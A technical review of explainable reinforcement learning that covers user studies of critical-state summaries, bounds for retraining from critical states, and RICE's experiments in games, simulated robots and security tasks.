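In 2018, Amir and Amir tested their *HIGHLIGHTS* clips on 40 people recruited online. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, after which the agents averaged about 2,260, 2,730 and 3,830 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents, with the scores hidden, and chose the one they would want to play for them. Each correct choice earned them 10 cents. Some summaries showed clips around the states with the widest gap between action values, some showed random moments, and some showed only the start of play.

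The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with the critical clips as with random ones. For example, if people chose correctly 70% of the time with random clips, they would do so about 85% of the time with critical clips. Clips from the start of play were much less helpful, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on. However, the difference between critical and random clips was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs of agents. In a second experiment, with 48 people, it was significant for all three pairs, and the odds were 3.1 times as high with critical clips.

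Participants often based their choice on a single event, such as a ghost catching Pac-Man, so a summary that included a rare mistake could mislead them. Amir and Amir suggest also showing how often each situation occurs.

An average score can hide important differences between agents, although it would have been enough to choose an agent in Ms. Pac-Man. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) compared two driving policies that crashed about equally often, once per 700 steps and once per 640. The second policy had less training and failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw both policies, either in ten critical states each, in random states, or in one minute of continuous driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in various traffic situations.

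People who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups made no such distinction. Those who had seen critical states also reported more trust in the better policy, but this difference was not significant. The main test pooled seven traffic situations, so it shows that these viewers were warier of the worse policy overall, but not that they would have stepped in at the right moments.

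Huang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 72 people to find out which flaws viewers notice. They put together sets of critical states for Pong by hand, each with at most one error. Trust fell sharply when a state showed the paddle making a wrong move, but not significantly when the set left out a state that belonged there. An agent that fails to recognize a dangerous situation will not list it as critical, so a viewer looking for faults has to notice that it is missing. Even with a flawless set, almost half the viewers would have taken control at a critical moment that the policy could handle.

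Guo and colleagues gave 30 people a similar task to test EDGE. Participants had to tell a well-trained You-Shall-Not-Pass agent from one that had overfitted to a single opponent. Of the 15 who saw EDGE's critical steps, 11 identified the well-trained agent, compared with 10 of the 15 who saw saliency maps. A difference of one person is too small to favour either method. The experiment also can't show whether either method helped, because no group judged the episodes without an explanation.

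*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison with 270 people. The task was to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker replaced some of the agent's actions. Participants had to pick the safer of two agents, only one of which had a safety mechanism. A third of them saw estimates of reward and risk at the agent's riskiest moments, a third saw a graph summarizing the whole policy, and a third saw the graph with the estimates added.

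Averaged over three safety mechanisms, 70% of participants chose correctly when shown only the risky moments, 84% when shown only the graph and 81% when shown both. For one mechanism, only 40% chose correctly from the risky moments, although it withstood the attack best. Shefin and colleagues suggest that the graphs helped because they showed whether the agent reached its goal. If so, some participants may just have recognized the outcome. The result is also only indirect evidence about critical states, because a collision may already be unavoidable at a high-risk moment.

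### Predicting what an agent will do

Predicting what an agent will do requires some knowledge of how it behaves, whereas choosing between two agents takes only an overall impression. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2021), Frost, Watkins and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal from one room of a four-room grid. Participants watched ten clips that began in that room. They then saw the agent start in another room, where it usually failed, and had to pick which of three videos showed what it actually did next.

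Participants who had seen critical states were right 14.6% of the time, compared with 4% for those who had seen random clips and 33.3% for guessing. One of the false continuations always reached the goal, and Frost and colleagues observed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Clips from the familiar room probably encouraged this assumption. Picking different clips would not have helped, because none of the recorded runs visited the room where the test began.

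A third group watched the agent start from places all over the grid, but was right only 36.4% of the time. Each group had just ten people. In a second task, other participants predicted whether an agent would succeed from a given room. The three groups scored between 63% and 69%, with no significant difference between them. Each agent in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so if the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always answered "fail" would have scored 75%.

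In the *xSRL* study, participants also answered questions about what the agent would do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would succeed. For agents without protection, participants averaged 48% accuracy with the risky moments alone and 60% with either version of the graph. For protected agents, they averaged 69% with the risky moments and 77% with the combination. The figure for the plain graph is uncertain because the paper gives an overall average of 74%, but its results for the three protected agents average 64%. All these scores combine prediction with explanation, so they don't separately measure how well participants could predict the agent's actions.

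*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests more specific tests, such as asking viewers to predict the agent's next several actions, its short-term goal or the action it ranks lowest. Asking for the lowest-ranked action would suit critical states well, because it would show whether a viewer understands what could go wrong there.

### Finding the cause of a fault

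To measure how well viewers find faults, researchers need a fault whose cause they know. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted such a fault in a highway-driving agent. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane and just above another car on the screen, after which it tried to hit other vehicles.

Thirteen graduate students watched two videos of the fault and guessed what triggered it. They then checked their guesses with one of two tools. Eight used ASQ-IT, a search program that finds clips matching a description, such as the car moving from lane 1 to lane 4. The other five could look through 40 clips that a version of *HIGHLIGHTS* had selected and ranked by importance.

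| | Search tool (8 people) | *HIGHLIGHTS* clips (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct trigger among the first guesses | 2 | 4 |
| Correct trigger as the final answer | 4 | 1 |

Three of the five people with *HIGHLIGHTS* clips abandoned the correct trigger for a vaguer one. They complained that they could not search for clips to test a guess. The clips also tended to show moments close to a crash, but did not necessarily include the event that triggered it.

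The groups are too small to show that the search tool is better, and their first guesses already differed before anyone checked them. But the result suggests that critical states are a poor tool for diagnosis unless people can also see what came before them or compare them with similar situations that ended well.

Recent studies of debugging tools for teams of language-model agents seldom have a known correct diagnosis to check participants' answers against. In *DiLLS* (2026), participants had to support their diagnoses with evidence because the researchers could not reliably mark them right or wrong, and nobody tested the proposed repairs. Participants rated the tool in *XAgen* (2025) above ordinary logs for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, but the 20-minute sessions were too short to work through repeated corrections. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent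 AI Systems* (2025) describes a tool that lets people edit an earlier message in a failed run. Six participants used it to look for errors and propose fixes. Rerunning the task from the edited message could test a diagnosis directly.

### Preferring an explanation

The EDGE study had a second part, which Guo and colleagues call "forensics". All 30 participants saw the same episodes with both kinds of explanation and said which better helped them understand why the agent had won or lost. Twenty-one chose EDGE. Guo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.008, but their calculation leaves out the probability of exactly 21 votes. The usual calculation includes it and gives about 0.02, so the preference is still unlikely to be due to chance. However, the study did not test whether participants could name the actual cause of a win or loss.

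Cheng and colleagues asked a similar question about StateMask. They recruited 41 people by convenience sampling (taking whoever is easy to reach), and 29% were experts or had published in the field. The participants watched Kick-And-Defend videos in which StateMask, EDGE, the lazy gap and a method based on state values had each marked the critical steps. They then chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. For a near-optimal agent, 71% chose StateMask's explanation, and for a sub-optimal one, 59% did.

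Both shares are well above the 25% expected from picking one of the four at random. Cheng and colleagues conclude that StateMask was best at helping people understand the agent's policy, but they measured agreement with intuition, which can be wrong. For example, a viewer might think the kick decided a penalty even though the robot had lost its balance several steps earlier. An explanation that correctly marked those earlier steps could lose votes.

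The lower share for the sub-optimal agent is a concern, because explanations of failure matter most for flawed agents. The difference is only about five people and may be due to chance, but a real difference would make sense if intuition is less reliable for an agent that behaves strangely.

Viewers' confidence does not reliably indicate their accuracy. When Amir and Amir's first group compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, critical clips led to better choices than random clips but did not make people more confident.

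### Judging whether an agent has improved

After retraining an agent, a developer has to decide whether the new policy is better than the old one. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, argue that ordinary summaries are of limited use for comparing agents because each summary is made without considering the other agent. The clips may miss situations where the two behave differently.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested a more direct comparison in a study of 280 people. Participants corrected an agent's moves in a grid world where it had to collect some coloured balls and avoid others. The program then proposed replacing the agent's policy with whichever of a set of ready-made policies agreed best with the corrections. One group saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected. Another saw them on the board where the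 two policies' scores differed most. A third group saw them on a random board, and a fourth saw no demonstration.

When the new policy was worse on average across 18 boards, people who saw the high-contrast board chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the corrected board. Satisfaction ratings did not reflect this large difference in how well people recognized harmful changes. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, and people felt that the corrected board showed more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent.

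Picking the high-contrast board required both policies' scores, and a developer who has those can just compare the averages. The demonstrations are more useful to someone who doesn't have the scores or who cares about things the scores don't measure.

The corrected board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board. When the change was an improvement there, viewers chose correctly 89.8% of the time with the corrected board and 77.7% with the high-contrast board. The same probably applies to retraining from a critical state. Replaying the merge would show whether the car now keeps its lane there, but not whether it has started to brake needlessly on the open road.

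## What theory predicts about retraining from critical states

Suppose the car from the earlier sections reaches the dangerous merge in only 1% of its trips. In 10,000 training episodes, it practises the merge about 100 times. If a quarter of the episodes start at the merge, it practises it about 2,575 times, nearly 26 times as often.

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) bases a theory of restarts on this. Methods such as PPO weight each state by how often the agent visits it, so a rare state has little influence on training even when the agent must handle it properly to do well. Ordinary training can also make a rare state rarer. In an example with two states, what the agent learned in one state led it to visit the other less, and the other state's share of visits fell from 20% to as low as one in ten million while performance hardly improved.

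Visiting the merge more often may still not be enough. For a simple policy with a separate setting for each action in each state, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, show that the training signal for an action is proportional to

(share of visits to the state) × (probability of the action) × (advantage of the action).

Restarts raise only the share of visits, which is why RICE, the refinement method of Cheng and colleagues, also rewards the agent for exploring.

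### How RICE retrains an agent

RICE begins with a trained agent and a mask network, which scores how much each state matters. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If the number is below a chosen probability p, run the agent to record a fresh trajectory, find the state that the mask network scores highest, and reset the simulator to it. Otherwise, start the episode normally.
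3. Let the agent act from there, and add a bonus to its reward whenever it reaches an unfamiliar state.
4. Update the policy with PPO.

The normal starts are meant to prevent overfitting. An earlier method from *StateMask* restarted only from critical states, and Cheng and colleagues found that this sometimes made agents worse.

The bonus comes from random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced. It uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, so it turns each observation into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations that the agent encounters. Its error is small for familiar observations and large for new ones, so the error can serve as a measure of novelty:

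new reward = r + λ × (prediction error)²,

where λ sets the size of the bonus.

Burda and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and some examples of another digit, and its error on that other digit fell as they added more examples of it. They also explain why the predictor should not forecast the next observation. An agent that earns a bonus when its forecasts are wrong may stop in front of a television showing static, because static is unpredictable. The target network's output isn't random in this way, because it is always the same for the same observation.

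At the merge, staying in the lane takes the car to road it has seldom seen, so the bonus encourages the right action. But leaving the road is also unfamiliar, so the bonus encourages that too. When Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus over an episode of the game Montezuma's Revenge, it sometimes peaked when the agent lost a life. The bonus gets the agent to try new things, but the agent has to learn from the ordinary reward which of them were good.

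The bonus shrinks as states become familiar. Cheng and colleagues count this as an advantage because the agent ends up pursuing the original reward. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists it as a drawback, along with the need to initialize the random network properly. Both views are reasonable, but the bonus fades too soon if the car has not yet learned to stay in its lane. A later variant, in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), draws the target network's output from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

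### How far the retrained agent can be from the best one

Cheng and colleagues support RICE with a bound from Kakade and Langford. The bound limits how far the retrained policy's expected return can fall below the best policy's when both begin from the normal starting states. The derivation takes four steps.

First, let the best policy drive. At each step, measure the advantage of its action over the retrained policy's usual behaviour. These advantages, discounted and added up, equal the whole gap:

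gap = 1/(1 − γ) × (average advantage of the best policy's actions in the states it visits).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) turns the discounted average back into a sum.

Next, let g(s) be the largest advantage of any action in state s. This is the gain still available there, and it is never negative. The best policy's action cannot have an advantage above g(s), so

gap ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × (average of g over the best policy's states).

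Training reduces g only in the states where the agent trains. The third step therefore assumes that training has gone well, meaning that the average of g over the training states is below a small number ε. The best policy may spend its time in other states. If its share of time in a state is never more than ten times the training agent's share, its average of g is below 10ε. In general,

gap ≤ ε/(1 − γ) × (largest ratio of the best policy's visits to the training visits).

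The training visits depend on the retrained policy, which nobody knows in advance. The last step replaces them with μ(s), the probability that a training episode starts in state s. The opening step of an episode carries a weight of 1 − γ in the discounted visits, so the training visits to s are at least (1 − γ)μ(s). This gives

gap ≤ ε/(1 − γ)² × maxₛ [ d\*(s) / μ(s) ],

where d\*(s) is the best policy's discounted share of time in state s.

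The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001 and a largest ratio of 10, it is 0.001 / 0.0001 × 10 = 100. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn a return above 1/(1 − γ), which is also 100, so the bound doesn't rule out a retrained agent that earns nothing. Much of the looseness comes from the last step. If the ratio of 10 applied to the actual training visits instead of the starting states, the third step would give a bound of 1.

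RICE's bound is looser still. Its starting distribution mixes a share β of critical states with normal starts. Cheng and colleagues keep only the critical part, which introduces a factor of 1/β that they treat as a constant and leave out of the formula. At β = 0.25, this factor makes the bound four times larger.

The third step is also a large assumption, because PPO doesn't guarantee a small ε. While the novelty bonus is active, PPO maximizes a different reward from the one ε refers to. A neural network also has limited capacity, and Kakade and Langford warn that a restricted model's best policy for the training starts may do poorly from the normal starts. They suggest mixing in normal starts, as RICE does, but don't prove that this solves the problem. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, point out that PPO's probability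 ratio corrects for the change in policy between rounds but not for the change in starting states, so they call a restart update a heuristic for improving normal runs.

### Why coverage matters anyway

Although the bound is loose, Agarwal and colleagues prove that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable for simple gradient methods. Their example is a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. In each state, one of four actions moves the agent forward. Suppose the chain has 602 states and the agent picks the forward action less than a quarter of the time in every state. The gradient, which the training algorithm uses to change the policy, is then smaller than 10⁻⁷¹. An algorithm that stops when the gradient is nearly zero would stop immediately, even though the policy's return is at least 75 below the best possible.

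Starting some episodes further along the chain would help, because the agent could reach the reward from there. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) shows that, in general, the ratio is finite only if training can start in every state that the best policy visits. If training starts are spread evenly over all states, the ratio is at most the number of states. Spreading them this way needs no explanation method, but a driving simulator has so many states that this upper bound is enormous.

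Agarwal and colleagues also study the natural policy gradient, a relative of PPO, and show that the number of updates it needs does not depend on the ratio. However, that result assumes exact gradients. An agent that learns from samples has to visit a state to estimate the advantages there, so coverage is still a problem.

### Critical states or random states?

The argument so far supports starting from a wider range of states. Cheng and colleagues make the stronger claim that critical states give a smaller bound than states drawn at random from the agent's trajectories. They argue that choosing states with the mask amounts to sampling from the states a better policy visits, and they assume that a better policy covers the best policy's states at least as well as a worse one does. If both were true, choosing states with the mask could not raise the ratio.

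The assumption about better policies is false in general. For example, if three roads end in rewards of 10, 5 and 0, the best policy always takes the first.

| | Road worth 10 | Road worth 5 | Road worth 0 | Average reward | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10% | 0% | 90% | 1 | 10 |
| Policy B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5 | infinite |

Policy B earns five times as much reward as policy A but never visits the best road, so states drawn from B's trips would never put the agent on it. States drawn from A's trips sometimes would. B is a typical local optimum, the situation RICE is supposed to fix.

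Cheng and colleagues check their assumption only in an environment with two states. It holds there because more time in the better state always means less time in the worse one, so any improvement brings the agent's state visits closer to the best policy's. With a third state, an agent can improve by spending more time in a mediocre state, without its visits getting closer to the best policy's.

The bound can also favour random states when only one policy is involved. Suppose a route has four stretches, each treated as a single state, and the agent and the best policy both spend a quarter of their time on each, ignoring discounting. Half the training episodes start normally, on the first stretch. If the other half start at random points, each later stretch gets an eighth of the starts, and the largest ratio is 0.25 / 0.125 = 2. If the other half all start at a critical state on the third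 stretch, no episode starts on the second or fourth, and the ratio is infinite. The bound therefore gives no reason to prefer critical restarts, but this doesn't show that they are worse in practice, because the agent would still drive through the second and fourth stretches in training.

Even a smaller bound would not guarantee a smaller gap. If the gap can be at most 100, lowering the bound from 400 to 200 does not exclude any possible gap.

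### Does the mask imply a better policy?

The other part of the argument is a lemma. It treats the mask's scores as weights on the agent's recorded visits, so a highly scored visit counts for more. Reweighting the visits to a state changes how often each action appears there, and therefore implies a new policy:

new probability of a ∝ (old probability of a) × w(s, a).

The proof correctly shows that if the weight w is larger for actions with higher action values, the new policy favours better actions and is at least as good as the old one. But the mask network receives only the state, so its weight is w(s), which is the same for every action in that state. The weight therefore cancels out, and the new policy is identical to the old one.

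Suppose the recordings contain 100 visits to the merge, with 75 lane changes and 25 decisions to stay. If the mask gives the merge a weight of 3, the counts become 225 and 75, and the car still changes lanes 75% of the time. The weighted data could imply a better policy only if the weights differed between the actions. With a weight of 1 for changing lanes and 5 for staying, the counts would be 75 and 125, and the car would stay 62.5% of the time.

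Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the network's input is only the state, but argue that the network implicitly accounts for the action. This could be true if the state determines the agent's action. But then the recordings contain only one action for each state, and no weighting can make another action more likely. A reset also restores only the state. Once the car is back at the merge, it chooses an action from its current policy, regardless of what it did in the recording.

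The chosen states also generally don't match how often any real policy visits each state. No policy can spend half its time at the merge, because it first has to drive there. Restarts are useful because they can skip the drive, but then an assumption about how often better policies visit each state no longer applies.

The proof also assumes that the better an action is compared with a random one, the more weight the mask gives it, so the agent's mistakes would get the least weight.

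Theory still supports training from a broader set of states while keeping some normal starts. There is no proof that the mask chooses those states better than chance, although Cheng and colleagues got better results in experiments with the mask than with random states.

### Other ways to choose the starting states

Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge of where the best policy tends to go. Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025), in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, get this knowledge from a few expert demonstrations. They look for "task critical states", which they define as states on the best path that the agent is unlikely to reach. The usual definition of a critical state depends instead on how much the choice of action matters.

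One method starts each training episode from a state in the demonstrations and records how long the agent lasts. The shorter the episode, the more likely the method is to start from that state again. With a limit of 200 steps, a state from which the agent lasts 50 steps gets a sampling weight of 0.75, and one from which it lasts 180 steps gets 0.1. Nearby states get similar weights. In a maze with a narrow passage between pits of lava, the method learned faster than competing methods that had 15 times as much expert data.

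The demonstrations cover the states that matter, because a successful expert has passed through them. They also exclude hopeless states, such as the moment before a crash. Short episodes would otherwise draw practice to these states, where it cannot help. But a developer who already has good demonstrations has less need to find critical states in the agent's own failures.

Chen and Xie show with a small calculation that improving a stage where the agent loses less often can raise its win rate more. Suppose an agent must pass two stages, with a 60% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second. It wins 30% of its runs, loses 40% in the first stage and loses 30% in the second. Another obvious rule, practising where the agent loses most often, would choose the first stage. But raising the chance of passing the first stage by ten points lifts the win rate to 35%, while raising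 the second by ten points lifts it to 36%.

They tested the rule in Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which winning at the highest difficulty takes several hundred decisions. They trained agents from scratch for two of the game's characters, with three initializations each and about 50 million decisions per training run. One group always started normally. The other two groups restarted half their episodes from saved states. One of them spread these restarts evenly over twelve kinds of situation, and the other spread them according to where the agent lost.

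| Average win rate | Normal starts only | Even restarts | Restarts by losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regent | 6.97% | 6.97% | 10.55% |
| Silent | 5.57% | 5.21% | 5.60% |

For Regent, restarting by losses did better than restarting evenly with all three initializations. For Silent, the difference was small and changed sign between initializations. Restarting evenly (middle column) gave the agents a broader range of starting states, which should help according to the theory, but it brought no gain for either character. With only three initializations the evidence is limited, but it suggests that broadening the starting states may not be enough.

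### The coverage condition

RICE can restart only from states that the agent has reached, so Cheng and colleagues assume that the agent already visits every state the best policy visits, even if it chooses badly there. Formally, the ratio of the best policy's visits to the agent's must stay below some constant C. They call this a "warm start". In a "cold start", the agent has seen very few of the states it needs. They expect the explanation not to help in that case and RICE to work like the novelty bonus alone, and they use the game Mountain Car as an example.

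The condition requires more than reaching the merge. If the car always changes lanes there, it never drives on the road ahead in its own lane. The best policy does, so the ratio is infinite and the condition fails. If the car stays in its lane 1% of the time, the ratio for that stretch is about 100. With ε and γ as before, even the tighter bound that uses actual visits would be at least 10 if training left that ratio unchanged.

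An agent in this position could still be easy to repair. Once the simulator puts the car at the merge, one exploratory decision to stay takes it to the missing stretch. The guarantee requires the condition, but RICE may work without it when the missing states are only a step or two away. If reaching them takes a long series of unfamiliar actions, the agent still has to do most of the exploration after restarting from its own states.

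### Critical states that the agent already handles

Even with good coverage, restarting from a critical state teaches the agent little if it already acts correctly there, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

The quantity g(s) from the derivation makes this precise. If the car always takes the same action at the merge, g equals the loss from that action. In the earlier example, that loss was 0 for keeping the lane and 15 for changing lanes. The most promising states for retraining are therefore those that have a large g and that a good policy would pass through, and a high importance score does not guarantee a large g.

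Cheng and colleagues propose filtering states by whether the policy has converged there, or by the temporal-difference error, which is the difference between the value the agent predicted for a state and the reward plus the discounted value it predicted for the next state. Either filter could remove states that the agent has mastered, but it could also remove states where the agent always makes the same mistake. The policy has converged in those states too, and if the value network correctly predicts the crash, the temporal-difference errors are close to zero.

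Chen and Xie use a different filter, which favours saved states with uncertain outcomes. After eight restarts from a state, their formula gives the state a weight of 1.1 if the agent lost four times, and 0.46 if it lost every time or never. This reduces practice on easy states and hopeless ones, but also on states where the agent always loses because of one mistake it could correct. Both groups of restarts in their experiment used this filter, so the results don't show how much it helped.

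The forced-action replays of Clifford F and colleagues would be a more direct check, because they can expose such a mistake even if the agent has never tried the better action.

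## Retraining experiments in games, simulated robots and security tasks

Theory does not settle whether restarting training from critical states works better than restarting from other states, so the question has to be tested experimentally. Most of the studies lack a control that restarts from random states, which is needed to isolate what the explanation contributes, but *RICE* includes one.

### Storing winning actions in a table

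Guo and colleagues published EDGE in 2021 with a repair method that involves no training. They collected games that the agent had lost and used EDGE to find five consecutive critical steps in each one. They then replayed each game ten times with random actions at those steps. When a replay ended in a win, they saved the random actions in a table with the states in which the agent took them. In new games, the agent takes the stored action if the table contains its current state, and follows its policy otherwise.

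A simulated robot's state consists of many positions and speeds and almost never recurs exactly, so Guo and colleagues counted two states as the same if the differences between their values added up to less than 0.0001.

They built tables from the steps picked out by EDGE and four other explanation methods, and tested each patched agent in 500 games, three times over. The win rate changed by the following percentage points:

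| Game | EDGE | RUDDER | Saliency | Attention | Rationale Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | +2.75 | +1.89 | −1.13 | −0.58 | −3.66 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | +2.91 | +1.76 | +0.92 | +0.44 | +1.68 |
| Kick-And-Defend | +1.21 | +0.96 | +1.17 | +0.57 | +1.21 |

EDGE's table helped in all three games, but a gain of 2.75 percentage points is only about 14 extra wins in 500 games, and Rationale Net did equally well in Kick-And-Defend. Three of the other tables made the Pong agent worse. An action that won a single replay may have won by luck, and the table repeats it every time the state comes up. Guo and colleagues suggest limiting the damage by following the table only some of the time. In their 2025 survey, Cheng and colleagues note that the method depends heavily on the number of replays and the size of the table.

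Some of the same researchers repeated the test for *StateMask* in 2023 and did not reproduce the gains. In Kick-And-Defend, tables from all four explanation methods they tried, including EDGE, left the win rate unchanged. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, EDGE's table again made no difference, and the best of the other tables raised the win rate by 0.75 points. Cheng and colleagues attribute these results to the fixed table, because the outcome depends on its quality. The repeated zeros also suggest that the agents seldom met a stored state again, as one would expect from such a strict matching rule.

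Guo and colleagues had far more success with a different repair. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner kept losing to an opponent that dropped to the ground on purpose, after which the runner fell over too. In the lost games, EDGE gave the highest weights to the steps in which the opponent did this. When Guo and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner at those steps, the win rate rose by 35.3 points. Hiding it at the steps chosen by the other methods raised the win rate by 8.5 to 25.4 points. Here the explanation helped people identify a specific cause, which they could remove without finding better actions. However, the researchers did not report what happens when the opponent is hidden for the whole game, a repair that would have needed no explanation method.

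### Training from critical states alone

StateMask's repair method uses training instead of the table. The program finds the most critical run of steps in each recorded episode, replays the episode up to the start of that run, and trains the policy from there to the end of the game. Because this changes the policy network, the agent can also apply what it learns to similar states.

Cheng and colleagues used restart states from four explanation methods. The table gives the gain in win rate, in percentage points:

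| Game | EDGE | State value | Lazy gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.13 | 0.53 | 1.47 | 1.87 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 0.07 | 1.07 | 0.12 | 2.42 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.37 |
| Connect 4 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.33 | 2.40 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 2.47 |
| DouDizhu | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Retraining from the states StateMask picked gave the largest gain in every game, and also in Pendulum, which has no winner. But the gains in the games were very small, with about nine extra wins per 500 games in Pong and two in DouDizhu. Some of these agents had little left to learn, and Cheng and colleagues left out three other games because the agents there were already close to optimal.

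The reported spreads make the gains look more certain than they are. Over three repetitions, the Pong gain had a standard deviation of 0.12 percentage points, which is less than one game in 500. If an agent wins about 90% of its games, its win rate over 500 independent games should vary by more than one percentage point by chance. The repetitions therefore probably shared most of their random events, so their close agreement is weak evidence of how the agent would do in new games.

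Weaker agents gained much more. Retraining from the states StateMask identified raised the win rate of agents taken from halfway through training by 13.6 points in Pong, 37.6 in Connect 4 and 69.0 in Breakthrough. The weakest of the three available Kick-And-Defend kickers gained 10.3 points. But the other explanation methods often produced gains nearly as large. In Breakthrough, the least successful one added 65.8 points, and in Connect 4 the lazy gap added 36.2.

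A half-trained agent would probably improve with almost any further training, so most of these gains may have little to do with the choice of states. Breakthrough is also a poor test of the methods because the agent ended up winning nearly every game in each case, which left little room for differences. The experiment needed two more groups, one that continued ordinary training and one that restarted from random states.

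### Comparing critical states with random ones

The tests of RICE, which mixes normal starts with critical states and adds an exploration bonus, included both groups. For the random-state control, Cheng and colleagues drew the restart states at random from the agent's trajectories and kept the rest of the method the same. This control is close to an existing method, PPO++, so it is also a realistic competitor.

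The table shows the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column gives the gain from random states as a share of the gain from critical states.

| Task | Before | Continued PPO | Random states | Critical states | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 (19) | 3,639 (17) | 3,649 (39) | 3,664 (21) | 86% |
| Walker2d | 3,769 (19) | 3,966 (9) | 3,970 (6) | 3,983 (3) | 94% |
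| Reacher | −5.79 (0.73) | −3.04 (0.04) | −3.11 (0.42) | −2.66 (0.03) | 86% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 (28) | 2,133 (4) | 2,132 (1) | 2,139 (3) | 94% |
| Selfish mining | 14.36 (0.24) | 14.93 (0.45) | 15.09 (0.28) | 16.56 (0.63) | 33% |
| Network defence | −23.64 (0.27) | −23.58 (0.37) | −25.94 (2.34) | −20.02 (0.32) | negative |
| Malware evasion | 42.2% (6.9) | 49.3% (8.6) | 48.6% (7.6) | 57.5% (8.7) | 42% |

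In Hopper, for example, retraining from critical states raised the score by 104.5 points and retraining from random states raised it by 89.5, so the mask network's choice of states accounts for 15 points of the gain. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either group and may be due to chance. In Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the differences are larger than the standard deviations but amount to about 0.3% of the score.

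Most of the improvement in the robot tasks came without restarts. Continued PPO achieved between 76% and 95% of RICE's gain, and in Reacher and HalfCheetah it did slightly better than random restarts with the exploration bonus. These robots repeat the same kind of movement throughout the episode and receive reward at almost every step, so there may be no decisive moment for a mask network to find.

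The results were different in the security tasks, where restarting from critical states worked better than restarting from random ones. In selfish mining, critical-state restarts raised the score by 2.20, and random restarts raised it by only 0.73. In network defence, the agent protects a company's computers and loses points while an intruder controls them. Cheng and colleagues started with the winning entry from a public competition, CAGE Challenge 2. Random restarts made this agent worse, while restarts from critical states cut its losses by about 15%. The scores after random restarts varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 2.34, but the average scores for the two methods are almost six points apart.

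The evidence from malware evasion is weaker. Retraining from critical states scored nine points higher than retraining from random ones, but both groups had standard deviations of about eight points. In driving, the eighth task, as in selfish mining, random restarts produced only a small part of the gain.

Cheng and colleagues chose the security tasks partly because their rewards are sparse. To test the effect of sparse rewards in the simulated robots, they withheld the reward in Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah until the robot had moved a certain distance. In the learning curves, critical states again did better than random ones, and continued PPO could not get the Walker2d agent past its bottleneck. The choice of restart states therefore probably matters most where few steps decide the outcome, although this pattern comes from a small number of tasks that differ in many other ways.

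The control may also have been at a disadvantage. Cheng and colleagues set the share of restarts and the size of the exploration bonus separately for each task. If they picked the values that worked best with critical states, other values might have suited random states better.

### Other explanations and other training methods

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether more accurate explanations lead to better agents. They kept RICE's training method but took the restart states from AIRS or from integrated gradients, a saliency method. In all four robot tasks, random states scored lowest, then integrated gradients, then AIRS, and the mask network scored highest. In Walker2d, the scores were 3,970, 3,972, 3,976 and 3,983, in that order. The differences are too small to matter much to a developer.

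StateMask's original mask worked about as well as the simplified one in RICE, with 16.49 against 16.56 in selfish mining and 57.2% against 57.5% in malware evasion. The simplified mask's assumption about random actions did not visibly harm retraining in these two tasks.

RICE's gains depended on both restarts from critical states and an exploration bonus. Cheng and colleagues varied the share of episodes that began in critical states and got the best results with a quarter or a half. Scores were low when all episodes began in critical states and when none did. With no restarts, RICE is PPO with an exploration bonus, so the bonus alone does not explain the gains. Removing the bonus also lowered scores, though its exact size made little difference.

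RICE also did better than two methods that reuse an agent's experience in other ways. Self-imitation learning trains an agent to repeat its best past decisions. It came closest to RICE in Reacher, scoring −2.87 to RICE's −2.66, but in HalfCheetah it scored 2,070, well below continued PPO. Cheng and colleagues point out that imitation cannot correct an error the agent made in all of its past episodes. Jump-start reinforcement learning uses the old policy to guide a new one through a series of training stages. It scored about the same as continued PPO in most tasks.

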